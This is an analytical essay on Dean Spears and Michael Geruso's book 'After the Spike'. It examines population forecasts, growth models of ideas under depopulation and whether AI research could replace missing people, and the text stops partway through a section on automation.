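# "After the Spike": Dean Spears and Michael Geruso on population decline, progress and AI

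## The book and its forecast of a peak and decline

*After the Spike* is a book about depopulation by Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin. Simon & Schuster published it in July 2025 and released the paperback in July 2026. By depopulation, they mean a decline in world population that continues generation after generation. Spears and Geruso expect the population to peak at about 10 billion within a few decades and then shrink, with no level at which the decline would stop on its own. They call the graph of this steep rise and fall the Spike.

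Spears and Geruso met as doctoral students at Princeton, where they shared an office. Spears later co-founded r.i.c.e., a nonprofit that works on child health in India, and several of the book's stories come from a hospital programme it supports in Uttar Pradesh. Geruso advised on population trends and health at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. They first presented the Spike in 2023, in a New York Times article and a research paper. The paper, later published in a journal as *Long-term population projections* (2024), by Spears, Vyas and colleagues, contains most of the technical detail behind the book's opening chapters.

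The book has four parts. Part I contains the forecast. Part II deals with the case against people: their effect on the planet, the burden of pregnancy and parenting, and the worry about adding lives to an imperfect world. Part III presents the case for people, including the argument that progress depends on their number, and Part IV covers what societies could do. Spears and Geruso make three main claims. They argue that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide choose to have too few children to replace their own generation. They also argue that stabilization, in which world population stops falling and stays roughly constant at whatever size, would be better overall than depopulation, and that nobody yet knows how to achieve stabilization.

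A reader could accept the forecast and reject the judgment about which future is better, or the reverse. The forecast's wording, "No future is more likely", could be true even if the future it describes had less than an even chance, as long as every alternative was less likely. Spears and Geruso do not name an ideal population size or call depopulation an immediate crisis, and they insist throughout the book that having children must remain a free choice.

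### From falling births to a falling population

The book uses "birth rate" to mean the average number of children per two adults. Demographers measure it as the total fertility rate, or children per woman. Replacement level is the birth rate at which each generation is as large as the last. It is slightly above two because parents have about 105 boys for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can have children.

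Annual births have probably already peaked. Spears and Geruso put the maximum at 146 million, in 2012, though their research paper, which used the UN's 2022 figures, gave 2014. Two-thirds of people now live in countries with birth rates below replacement, and these are no longer only rich countries. The rate is 1.5 in the European Union, 1.6 in the United States, and below two in Mexico, Brazil and Thailand. India's most recent national survey found a rate of two in 2020. Sub-Saharan Africa is the one major region still well above replacement. In *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, Spears put its rate at a little over four, down from more than six in 1950. He compared it with Uttar Pradesh two or three decades ago, which had a birth rate near four and low literacy among women. Uttar Pradesh's rate is now 2.3, and young women there want about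 1.9 children.

World population keeps growing in the meantime because people are living longer and the large generations born when birth rates were higher are now having their own children. Demographers call the second effect population momentum. Population peaks when annual births fall to the number of annual deaths.

Forecasters disagree about when the population will peak. The UN expects the peak in the 2080s, and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria expects it slightly earlier that decade. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington expects it around 2064, as MoneyWeek reported in *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy*, largely because it thinks birth rates in sub-Saharan Africa and other poorer regions will fall faster. IHME's forecast, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population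 scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, treats girls' education and access to contraception as the key drivers of falling birth rates. Spears and Geruso regard a twenty-year gap as trivial on the timescale of human history, which seems fair for their purposes.

The UN's current forecast, announced in July 2024, is that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100 (United Nations, 2024). The UN has not revised its main figures in 2026, and in October its Population Division still presented the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects* as its flagship report. Our World in Data (2026) lists an interim update, but it changed only the numbers for Togo. According to Engelman (2026), the next full edition should appear in mid-2027.

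The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued in August 2026 that global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate, which the UN doesn't expect for another two decades. Aris (2026) reports their reasoning in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20, because more children die young in poor countries, and they found that 37 countries had recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN projected. They project that the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056. If they are right, the peak will come sooner than Spears and Geruso forecast.

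The UN forecast, however, stops at 2100, when the population would be only about 100 million below its peak. Population Matters, a British charity that campaigns for a smaller population, raises this point against the book in a publication also titled *After the Spike*. The point is correct, so nearly all of the downward side of the Spike comes from assumptions that Spears and Geruso chose.

Spears and colleagues assume that birth and death rates follow the UN's medium projection to 2100. They leave out migration, which makes almost no difference to a world total. After 2100, each country's birth rate moves by 3% every five years until it reaches a common long-run level, while life expectancy rises to 100. The model covers 236 countries and areas in five-year steps, ageing each group, subtracting deaths and adding births. The paper's central long-run birth rate is 1.66, the American figure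 for 2020, while the book uses 1.6. About a third of people already live in countries below 1.66, so the scenario requires birth rates there to rise. The paper describes only what would follow if birth rates settled at such levels. The book also claims that they probably will, which needs separate evidence.

### The arithmetic of decline

A short calculation reproduces most of the result. With a replacement level of 2.07 and a birth rate of 1.6, each generation is 1.6 ÷ 2.07, or 77%, as large as the one before. If a generation is 30 years, the population shrinks each decade to the cube root of 0.77, or about 92%, of its former size, a loss of 8%. At a birth rate of 1.5, the loss is 10% a decade.

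| Long-run birth rate | Size of each generation relative to the last | Decline per decade | Time to fall from 10 billion to 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 87% | 5% | about 345 years |
| 1.6 | 77% | 8% | about 190 years |
| 1.5 | 72% | 10% | about 150 years |
| 1.2 | 58% | 17% | about 90 years |

The book states that the world population could fall from 10 billion to below 2 billion within three hundred years. At 1.6 children per woman, the steady decline takes about 190 years, but the peak is some sixty years off and population momentum slows the first decades of the descent, so three centuries from now is about right. The full model gives a similar result. Spears and colleagues find that the period with more than 2 billion people alive would last about 400 years, of which roughly a century has passed. The date is sensitive to the birth rate. At 1.8, today's rate in Latin America,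 the world would still have about 2.5 billion people after 300 years of steady decline. People living through that decline would have far longer to respond, although the curve would look much the same on a graph that starts in 10,000 BCE.

Spears and Geruso use the same model to estimate how many people will ever be born. There have been about 120 billion births so far, and if birth rates stay below replacement, the total will never pass 150 billion. Four-fifths of all the people who will ever live would then already have been born.

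If birth rates instead recover, the population stabilizes at a size that depends on when the recovery began. If the population is losing 8% a decade, a recovery that starts ten years later starts from a base 8% smaller. Growth or decline after that point is proportionally the same, so the final population is also permanently 8% smaller. The paper's figure is slightly lower, 0.7% for each year of delay and 19% for each generation, because it uses a birth rate of 1.66 children per woman. Longer delays make a very large difference. A recovery that begins in 2125 leads to a stable world population of about 8 billion, whereas one that begins in 2175 could lead to between 2 and 4 billion if birth rates had first fallen low. The authors' answer to readers who expect a rebound sooner or later is that its date matters even if they are right.

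### The record of 26 countries

Their main evidence against an automatic rebound comes from completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years. It is a steadier guide than annual birth rates, which dip when women postpone having children and recover when the postponed births arrive. Since 1950, completed cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 26 countries with good enough statistics (27 in the research paper), and it has not returned to replacement in any of them. Several of these countries' governments believe they have policies to support parents.

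This is good evidence against the idea that low birth rates correct themselves within a few decades. If emptier schools or cheaper housing reliably led people to have larger families again, at least one of the 26 should have begun to show it.

The record is much weaker evidence about the next two centuries. The paper counts women born since 1950, and those born after about 1980 have not finished having children, so each country supplies at most one generation of observation. Even if the 26 countries were independent trials of a full generation each, finding no recoveries would be compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a chance of up to 11% per generation that a country recovers. Over two hundred years, or nearly seven generations, that upper limit compounds to slightly better than even odds, though a recovery of the world average would need many countries to recover at once. The calculation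 also overstates the evidence, because the 26 are not independent. Most are rich societies that passed through the same decades with similar economies and media. Spears told Hear This Idea that the record is "not proof".

As further support, the paper cites Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, who build statistical population forecasts and estimate a 90% chance that global fertility will be below replacement in 2250 and again in 2300. It also cites the "low fertility trap" proposed by Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues, in which norms, workplaces and policies adapt to small families and so make larger ones harder to choose. Both make it plausible that low fertility will persist, but neither is based on a case of low birth rates lasting for centuries, because no country has had one.

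### High-fertility groups

Some critics expect the recovery to come from selection. Certain communities have many children, who tend to have large families in turn, so their descendants should eventually make up most of the population and raise average fertility. Collins and Page (2019) model this formally in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. The economist Robin Hanson gives their numbers in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. With a heritability of 0.3 per generation, meaning roughly that children keep three-tenths of their parents' difference from the average, world fertility in their model begins to rise around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman in 2100, compared with 1.82 without inheritance.

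Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, including Spears and Geruso, dispute the conclusion in a 2022 paper, *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long term population growth*. Children's fertility can resemble their parents' while birth rates fall in every group at once, and survey data from many countries show declines in essentially every population and sub-population examined. In the podcast interview, Spears added that people leave groups, and that a group with a birth rate of three would produce lasting growth only if all its descendants, including those who left, kept to that rate. The book's example is the Catholics of Quebec, who had very large families in the mid-twentieth century. Their birth rates fell, and many of their descendants stopped calling themselves Catholic.

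The strength of this reply depends on how many children a group has and how many of them stay. A group that averages three children per couple and loses a third of them to the surrounding culture keeps two, which is below replacement, so it shrinks. A group that averages six and keeps four-fifths of them more than doubles every generation. Starting from one million members, it would pass one billion in about 250 years, around the time when the Spike falls towards 2 billion. The disagreement is therefore about whether any community could maintain both its family size and its retention rate for eight generations while growing a thousandfold. Spears thinks human culture is too unstable for that. The example of Quebec supports his view, but a single sufficiently cohesive community would prove him wrong.

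### Artificial wombs and easier parenting

Technology might also raise birth rates by making children easier to have. The book's prologue names AI, gene editing, longer lives and artificial wombs, but Spears and Geruso doubt that any of them would automatically reverse the trend. When Spears and colleagues raise life expectancy from 100 to 120 in their model, the decline hardly changes, because most of the added years come after the age of childbearing.

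Spears discussed artificial wombs on the podcast using a thought experiment from the book: how many times would people press a button that delivers a baby without a pregnancy? His own family went through three miscarriages, and he said the button would have spared them a great deal of grief, but they would still have stopped at two children. Pregnancy is one burden among many, and the long nights and years of work come afterwards. Washing machines, dishwashers and infant formula also made parenting easier, but birth rates still fell.

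The argument is convincing for artificial wombs but less so for AI childcare. A washing machine reduces the housework that comes with a child, but it can't look after a sick child at night. An AI system that parents trusted to do that would reduce the burden that Spears says the button leaves untouched, so past appliances are a poor guide to its effect. But Spears also points out that parents give up other things they could do with their time, and the technology that eases childcare would probably improve careers, travel and entertainment too. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

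### Demographers who distrust long projections

Stevenson, Clark and colleagues raise a more general doubt about forecasting in *Don't Panic*, an August 2025 briefing by eight population researchers. They argue that projections work well when conditions change slowly and become less accurate the further ahead they run. Their example is the American baby boom. Experts in the 1930s and 1940s saw low birth rates and assumed they would last. In 1946 the Social Security Administration prepared four projections of the US population, and by 1950 the actual population had exceeded even the highest. The gap widened each year because errors in birth rates compound. The baby boom is also relevant to the 26-country record, which starts with women born in 1950 and so leaves out the mothers behind this best-known reversal of low fertility.

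Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating the chance of a peak and decline. In 2004 the UN extended its projections to 2300. *Dimensions of global population projections* recounts that the UN assumed birth rates very close to replacement, which produced a stable world population of about 9 billion. As late as 2014, leading demographers thought a peak within this century unlikely. The UN's 2024 projection for the population in 2100 is 700 million lower than its projection from a decade earlier. Spears and Geruso's forecast is still uncertain, but a forecast of stabilization also depends on an assumption about birth rates, and it currently has less evidence to support it.

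Spears and Geruso do not expect the world's population to follow their projected curve all the way down. They write that a loss of 8 billion people would cause something to go wrong before then. This might be a catastrophe that a larger population could have survived, or a collapse in living standards that returned humanity to the poverty and larger families of its past.

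## Why the authors expect fewer people to mean slower progress

Spears and Geruso argue in Part III that a smaller population would be poorer per person in the long run, because people make one another better off. People discover things that everyone else can use, and their demand for things makes those things worth providing. The forecast alone doesn't show that depopulation would be bad for anyone, since a smaller population would be richer per person if the world had a fixed amount of wealth to share. Neither argument depends on ageing or pensions, which Spears and Geruso treat as a separate and more immediate problem.

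### Ideas as a shared resource

Spears gave the example on Hear This Idea of a child who takes an antibiotic pill for an infection. The pill is used up, but the next doctor can still use its formula and the germ theory of disease behind it. Economists call such knowledge non-rival, meaning any number of people can use it without using it up. A world of 10 billion people doesn't use up its knowledge of chemistry any faster than a world of 5 billion, and it has twice as many people who might add to that knowledge.

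Ideas also spread between countries. In an essay for the newsletter Briefing Book, Geruso and Spears give the example of the researchers in Japan who worked out how to make LEDs give bright white light, which people everywhere now use. Geruso and Spears therefore care about the size of the world's population more than any one country's. Immigration can ease a national labour shortage, but it doesn't increase the world's population.

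The book's examples of progress are often humble, and Wise quotes several in *Burn out or fade away*, an essay on the book. Doctors at a cholera hospital in Bangladesh first mixed oral rehydration salts in the 1960s, and Ruth Wakefield invented the chocolate chip cookie in 1938 while trying to improve a butterscotch one. Spears and Geruso think progress comes from nurses, cooks and teachers who find slightly better ways to do their jobs, as well as from laboratories. A smaller population would have fewer of these people, so protecting its laboratories would not be enough to protect progress.

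For historical evidence, Spears and Geruso point out that population and living standards both soared in the last two hundred years. They say each caused the other, since progress kept more children alive and those children grew up to contribute to progress. That is plausible, but schooling, trade and scientific method spread over the same period, so we can't tell from the history alone how much of the progress came from having more people.

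### What other people's demand pays for

Some services exist only if enough people use them. A restaurant has to pay its rent before it serves a single meal, and if too few customers come to cover that fixed cost, it closes for all of them. A bus route, a sewer and a hospital department also need enough users. Spears gives the example of a pie. No baker will bake a whole pie for one person, so each customer's slice depends on there being other customers, though people tend to think of others as taking slices they could have had themselves. His interviewer added the example of a disease that affects one person in five million. In a world of a million people, no doctor could specialise in it.

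The India Forum's review (2025) describes the same argument in the book, with examples from restaurants to healthcare. Geruso and Spears's best evidence for it comes from Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who studied drug development as the American baby boomers reached middle age. They found that a 1% increase in the size of a drug's potential market led to a 4% increase in the number of new drugs entering that market. This shows that companies follow demand when they decide what to work on, but not that a world with 1% fewer people would get 4% fewer drugs, because some of the extra research on middle-aged patients may have replaced research on other patients.

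The argument is also weaker for goods that need only local customers, such as a bus route, because a smaller world population could still live in dense towns. London and New York already had underground railways when the world had 2 billion people. The argument is stronger for a treatment for a very rare disease, which needs patients from all over the world, so moving people closer together doesn't help. Higher incomes could make up for some of the missing customers, but the effect is limited because wages are a large part of most fixed costs and rise with incomes too.

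Shrinking may also cost more than being small. *Demographic Headwinds* (Kearney and Pardue, 2026) describes the economist Jeffrey Clemens's comparison of enrolment and spending in American school districts. The cost per pupil rose four times as much when enrolment fell by 10% as it dropped when enrolment grew by 10%. Districts can't easily close a tenth of a school. A town that shrinks once and then stabilizes can eventually finish adjusting, but under depopulation the closures continue. This seems to me the clearest advantage of stabilization on the demand side, since it holds whatever size the population settles at.

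### Jones's model of a shrinking population

The argument about ideas has a standard mathematical form. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens to economists' usual models of growth if population declines instead of growing or holding steady. One of these is the semi-endogenous growth model, in which people produce ideas, ideas get harder to find, and lasting growth needs a growing research effort. Its central equation is

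g = α N^λ A^(−β)

where g is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, A is that stock, N is the population and α is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra people help. If λ is 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Jones uses the whole population for N and treats everyone as an occasional source of ideas. Counting only researchers would give the same results as long as they were a constant share of the population.

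There is good evidence that β is well above zero. *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy* reports that maintaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Jones takes his values from such case studies, which suggest that β is about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is three-quarters.

The equation's implications are easier to see with A^β than with A. If A grows at rate g, A^β grows at rate βg, so it increases each year by βg × A^β. Substituting the equation for g cancels the A terms and leaves a yearly increase of βαN^λ, which depends only on the number of people. A^β therefore works as a running total of research effort.

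Now set both A and N to 1 today, which makes α equal to today's growth rate, g₀. With a constant population, the total increases by βg₀ every year, and after t years

A = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

This has no upper limit, although growth keeps slowing. If the population shrinks at a rate η, each year's addition is smaller than the last, and all the future additions together come to only βg₀/(λη). The stock of ideas can then never rise above

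(1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

times its present level. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. Living standards level off while the population dwindles towards nothing.

Suppose that λ = 1, β = 3, current growth is 2% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, roughly what a birth rate of 1.5 would produce. Suppose also that income per person rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. The shrinking population will do only as much research in its entire future as a stable one does in the next hundred years, so the ceiling on income per person is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9, times today's level.

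The table compares income per person, as a multiple of today's, in three populations that start at the same size. The middle population shrinks by 1% a year for 69 years, until it has halved, and then stabilizes.

| Years from the start | Stable | Halves, then stabilizes | Keeps shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.91 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| 300 | 2.67 | 2.22 | 1.89 |
| 500 | 3.14 | 2.57 | 1.91 |
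| Ceiling | none | none | 1.91 |

The loss from depopulation is large but builds slowly. People in the shrinking population are 6% poorer than they would have been after fifty years, 12% poorer after a century and 29% poorer after three centuries. Someone living through the first decades would hardly notice. The middle column also supports the authors' refusal to name an ideal population size, because living standards can still rise without limit if the population stabilizes at half its original size.

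These exact figures deserve little weight. Jones starts from productivity growth of 1% a year and gets a ceiling 60–90% above today's income. A birth rate of 1.6 instead of 1.5 would raise the ceiling in the example from 1.9 to 2.0. The general shape holds for any positive values of β and η.

Income growth also slows if the population stabilizes, falling from 2% a year to 0.3% within a century. By then, income would be 1.91 times today's level under stabilization and 1.69 times under depopulation, compared with more than seven times if growth had continued at 2%. Keeping growth at 2% would require research effort to increase by 6% a year forever. So in this model most of the slowdown comes from the end of growth in the number of researchers, which stabilization wouldn't prevent. Depopulation accounts for only the gap between 1.91 and 1.69 in the first century, though the gap keeps widening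 after that.

The income gap between a stable and a shrinking population depends heavily on β. Spears often credits the argument about ideas to Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on it. In the simplified version of Romer's model that Jones analyses, ideas don't get harder to find, so β is zero and a stable population's income can grow by 2% a year indefinitely. A population shrinking by 1% a year would have less than half that income after a century. Stabilizing the population makes far more difference in this model, but the model fits the evidence on research productivity poorly.

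*Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, uses a different argument to reach the bleak conclusion that innovation "grinds to a halt" as the economy shrinks. It ties the number of innovations each year to the size of the economy, so an economy at half its peak size would innovate at no more than half its peak rate. The decline would be more gradual than the quoted phrase suggests.

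### Geniuses in small populations

In the podcast episode *Dean Spears & Michael Geruso on Why We Need More People*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk raised the objection that an affluent world of 2 billion might make about as many discoveries as one of 10 billion. He suggested that Plato and Michelangelo, who lived in worlds with a small fraction of today's population, perhaps contributed to so many fields because they had less to learn and fewer competitors.

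Geruso replied that people like Newton had already made the easier discoveries, so progress at the same rate now takes bigger teams and a larger share of the population. His example was the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which drew on decades of work by specialists in many fields and countries. No single person could have produced them the way Newton wrote the *Principia*. Mounk found this convincing and added that a company would assemble such a team only if it expected enough customers.

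I think Geruso is right about this, but his answer depends on ideas getting harder to find, which is also why growth would fade even if the population were stable. Anyone who answers Mounk this way has to accept the high value of β and the modest first-century gap that goes with it.

### Turning more people into researchers

A more serious objection is that so few people do research now that a smaller population could have just as many researchers. *Shrinking without sinking* (2025), which argues that population decline need not be a catastrophe, notes that even in Israel, the country with the largest share of its workforce in research and development, that share is only 1%. In Pakistan, fewer than one person in 10,000 works in technology or research. The article attributes this to poor schooling and a bad business environment, and it is hard to see how a larger population would fix either.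 Umapathi and Gailey (2025), in *There is no ‘optimal’ population size*, likewise argue that a society's success depends more on its people's health and abilities than on their number, though they also think birth rates will need to recover.

Lower birth rates might even help to pay for the change. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) notes that societies with fewer children need to spend less on housing and childcare, which leaves more for research. But an ageing population needs more spending on care. In countries with declining populations, the share of people aged 65 and over will rise from 17% to 31% between 2025 and 2050.

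Geruso and Spears point out that even if half of a population of 1 billion worked on innovation of some kind, they would produce less innovation than 10% of a population of 10 billion would. But 10% is ten times the share of Israel's population that works in research and development. At more familiar levels, a population of 1 billion with 1% of its people in research would have 10 million researchers, as many as a population of 10 billion with 0.1%.

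In the same model, if the shrinking population in the example raised its research share tenfold at the start, and the new researchers were as good as the old ones, its income ceiling would rise from 1.9 to 3.9 times today's level. A stable population that kept today's research share would need a thousand years to reach that income. This overstates the gain, because the new researchers probably wouldn't be as good on average and would duplicate some of one another's work. Even so, for the next century or two, the share of people who do research looks far more important than whether the population is stable or shrinking.

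The authors have two better replies than their arithmetic. First, a stable population could also educate its people and fund its scientists, and would then make more progress than a shrinking population that did the same. Second, the share of people in research can't rise above 100%, while population can keep falling, so raising that share can't offset the decline forever. Neither reply makes higher birth rates an urgent way to promote progress, and Geruso and Spears don't claim otherwise. They write that higher birth rates would bring no benefit for at least a generation, and that funding science, or just not cancelling vaccine research, would do much more in the short run.

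### Countries that already have fewer births

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found in a 2026 working paper that countries with lower birth rates did better economically, the opposite of what one might expect if fewer people meant slower progress. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) summarises the paper. Countries with one fewer annual birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26% higher output per worker in 2020. Lower birth rates also went with faster productivity growth and more patents for labour-saving technology. A comparison of 722 local labour markets in the United States gave similar results for wages. The researchers suggest that a shortage of workers pushes companies to automate.

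This is strong evidence against the idea that a country with few births must stagnate. It bears much less on Spears and Geruso's claim, because each of these countries could use ideas from all the others, and the world's population more than tripled over the period. A country with few young people could buy machines that engineers elsewhere had designed for a growing world market. Nobody can observe a world in which births had fallen everywhere at once, so researchers have to estimate the worldwide effect with models like Jones's.

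Fewer workers also means more machines and buildings for each of them. *Shrinking without sinking* cites work by the economist David Weil, who found that consumption per person would be about the same whether fertility was consistently low or high. Jones doesn't expect this extra capital to sustain growth. Capital wears out by 3–5% or more a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1%, so capital per person would rise once and eventually settle at a constant level.

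### Could productivity keep rising anyway?

Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, add research spending to a model of this kind. In their model, knowledge raises output, which pays for research that produces more knowledge. They write that if this loop is strong enough, productivity and output can "outpace the declining population".

In the usual version of their model, knowledge outpaces population only in the sense that it declines more slowly. It declines because the model, unlike Jones's, lets old knowledge go out of date, and a shrinking research workforce can't replace everything that is lost. A possible historical precedent is Tasmania, where the stock of technology declined over thousands of years in a small, isolated population. The economist Michael Kremer, who discussed the case, thought such losses were probably of limited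 importance for the world as a whole.

For knowledge to keep rising while population falls, the loop has to satisfy a demanding condition:

β(1 − k) < a × h

Here β has the same meaning as before, k and a are the percentage increases in output from 1% more capital and 1% more knowledge, and h is the percentage increase in new ideas from 1% more research spending. With β = 3, k = ⅓ and a = 1, h would have to be greater than 2, which means that doubling research spending would have to more than quadruple the flow of new ideas. Jones assumes that doubling the number of people at most doubles that flow. Even if the condition held, the resulting growth path would be unstable, so an economy that started slightly off it would not generally return.

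Output per person could still rise while knowledge declined, but only if capital and labour together had diminishing returns. They might where land was scarce, because a smaller population would have more land per person. The economist Kevin Kuruc finds that shortages of natural resources now do little to hold back living standards, so a smaller population would probably gain little in this way.

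## Whether AI can make up for the missing people

In Jones's model, living standards can rise only so far because only people produce ideas. If machines could produce them too, a shrinking population might keep getting richer, and the book's argument about progress would be much weaker.

In the prologue passage that mentions AI, Spears and Geruso write that "a weird future is unlikely to come to the rescue", meaning that it is unlikely to bring a recovery in birth rates. In interviews, Spears discussed the separate question of whether AI could do the work of people who are never born.

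### Spears's replies

The interviewer for Hear This Idea asked what would be left of the case for people if machines took over producing ideas. Spears replied that producing ideas is only part of the case. People also matter as customers, and he doubted that AI would want the things people want. A shop is more likely to sell sandwiches if two people want them than if only one does, however cheap AI makes them to produce. Most important, in his view, is that good lives need someone to live them, though he allowed an exception if AI turned out to enjoy things in a way that matters morally.

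Even for ideas, he said, AI might complement people, making each person's work more valuable, rather than replacing them. Waterwheels, factories, pencils and spreadsheets all made people more productive. If AI does the same, more people would mean more teams of humans and computers. He said he didn't know whether AI is on that path.

Spears was more confident in an interview with James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!* Pethokoukis suggested that the remaining scientists would have AI research assistants. Spears answered that this would make those scientists more important, so "it's all the bigger loss to have fewer people". He also objected to the idea that the world might already have plenty of technology, because any progress people could have made and didn't is a loss. The publicity for another interview, BCG Henderson Institute's *After the Spike with Dean Spears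 and Michael Geruso*, is much firmer than "I don't know". It says the interview will explain why AI and robotics "will not replace humans".

### If AI can do the whole job

The case against Spears is that AI could do the work of the missing researchers. A human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate, and most of their skill is lost when they retire. A company that trained an AI system to do research could run as many copies as it had chips for. Skill at research would then be non-rival, like the formula for an antibiotic, and the supply of researchers would depend on factories and power stations instead of births.

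Jones's growth equation needs only one change to include this. Let M be the number of machine researchers, counted so that one of them does as much as one person. If they are perfect substitutes for people, the two numbers simply add up:

g = α (N + M)^λ A^(−β)

Suppose M grows at a steady rate m while the population N is constant or shrinking. The machines eventually do nearly all the research, and total effort grows at m too. Growth in ideas can then hold steady only if the help from extra researchers, which grows at λm, exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

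g = λm/β

Income growth no longer depends on population. With λ = 1 and β = 3, as before, machine research that grows by 6% a year keeps income growing by 2% a year forever, whether the population is stable, halved or heading towards zero.

Without AI, growth in the model fades even if the population is stable. Machines would also solve that problem, so anyone who wants fast progress over the next few centuries has more reason to care about m than about the birth rate.

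### If some of the work still needs people

The result depends on machines being able to do every part of research. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the growth model) doubts that they will. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, he argues from the history of innovation that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only humans can clear.

To add a bottleneck to the model, suppose people must still do a share s of the work in every research project, and AI does the rest instantly and for free. Each person can then finish 1/s times as many projects as before, so total research effort is N/s. If s is one-tenth, AI multiplies research by ten. But the total is still proportional to the population, so it shrinks as the population does, and income again has a ceiling. In the earlier example, with the population falling by 1% a year, the tenfold increase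 in research raises that ceiling from 1.9 times today's income to 3.9 times. If AI only doubled research and then improved no further, the ceiling would be about 2.4 times today's income.

The table shows income under each possibility, again as a multiple of today's. In the last row, the capacity of machine researchers starts at one-hundredth that of all human researchers and grows by 6% a year.

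| Role of AI in research | Stable, 100 years | Shrinking, 100 years | Stable, 200 years | Shrinking, 200 years | Ceiling if shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.35 | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| Does nine-tenths of every project | 3.94 | 3.39 | 4.95 | 3.75 | 3.94 |
| Can do everything | 2.23 | 2.07 | 11.79 | 11.78 | none |

The bottom row looks unimpressive after a century only because the machines start from so little. The starting point and the 6% rate are both assumptions, and with a faster rate the takeoff would come decades earlier.

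The middle row is a reasonable model of what Spears means by a complement, and it supports what he told Pethokoukis. With AI, each missing person means ten times as much lost research. After a century, the gap between the stable and shrinking populations is more than half of today's income, compared with less than a quarter without AI. But people in the shrinking population with AI are about three-quarters richer than people in the stable population without it. AI raises living standards in both populations, and the proportional loss from depopulation barely changes, from 12% to 14%. The complement reply is therefore a reason to think people would still be worth having for the sake of progress, but it gives no reason to expect stagnation.

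The ceiling in the middle row also assumes that the human share stays at one-tenth forever. If AI gradually took over more of the remaining work, research could keep growing while the population fell. To cancel out a population decline of 1% a year, the human share would need to halve only every 69 years, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, which is very slow compared with recent AI progress. The ceiling holds in the long run only if there is some core of research that machines never become able to do. Benjamin Jones's history is some evidence for such a core, but the machines in that history couldn't do research at all.

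### A smaller workforce

Most public discussion of AI and low birth rates is about ordinary workers, and Spears and Geruso concede much of the case that AI can make up for missing ones. In their Briefing Book essay, they list job automation and immigration as near-term solutions to a shortage of workers.

The British economist Adair Turner, who once led the UK's Pensions Commission, goes much further in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*. Jane O'Sullivan summarises his essay in *Two prominent economists talk up population decline*, written for The Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations. Turner thinks birth rates between 1.5 and 2 are probably better for human welfare than rates above replacement. He expects that by 2100 less than 1% of the world's people could grow all its food, and that manufacturing, transport and logistics could need a similarly small share.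 With so much work automated, he writes, "finding enough workers will hardly be a major challenge". He also expects a shrinking labour supply to raise low earners' wages, which would offset some of the inequality AI might cause.

Turner compares Japan with Britain. Immigration has recently increased Britain's population, while its output per person has grown weakly. Japan has 4 million fewer people than in 2000 and, by his account, its output per person has grown faster. This is a good answer to the claim that population decline must bring economic failure, but two countries can't show that a falling population helps, and Britain's weak growth has many other possible causes. Japan could also use inventions from the rest of the world.

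Even people who welcome a smaller workforce see risks in a very low birth rate that lasts. Retirement Income Journal's *America's Baby Bust* similarly argues that a slightly shrinking supply of workers may encourage companies to raise productivity, and notes that people in Japan and China worry less about robots taking jobs than people in the West. But it warns that a birth rate as low as 1.4 would cause major problems if it became permanent. Turner likewise concedes that South Korea's rate, about 0.8, could be a challenge if it lasted for decades.

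The Vox report *Which matters more for the economy — babies or robots?* discusses two opposite fears, that there will be too few workers and that there will be too few jobs. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The International Monetary Fund found that employment rates fell more in the American regions that adopted AI fastest between 2010 and 2021. The report asks whether the two problems might cancel each other out. It also notes that many of the people who study them never talk to each other, partly because demographers think in decades and technologists in years.

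A shortage of workers and job losses from AI could cancel out in the totals while both problems remained. A country could have too few nurses and too many unemployed office workers at the same time, and whoever earned the income from the machines would still have to fund pensions. Neither problem has much to do with the book's long-run claim, though. A world in which robots did all the routine work could still run short of new ideas or customers.

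### Who buys what the machines make

The best evidence that automation can replace missing workers comes from the study by Acemoglu, Autor, Beirne and Scott. As the MIT Stone Center explains in *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), countries with lower birth rates moved their exports towards high-tech industries. Output per worker rose enough that total output didn't fall, which the center says standard growth models wouldn't predict.

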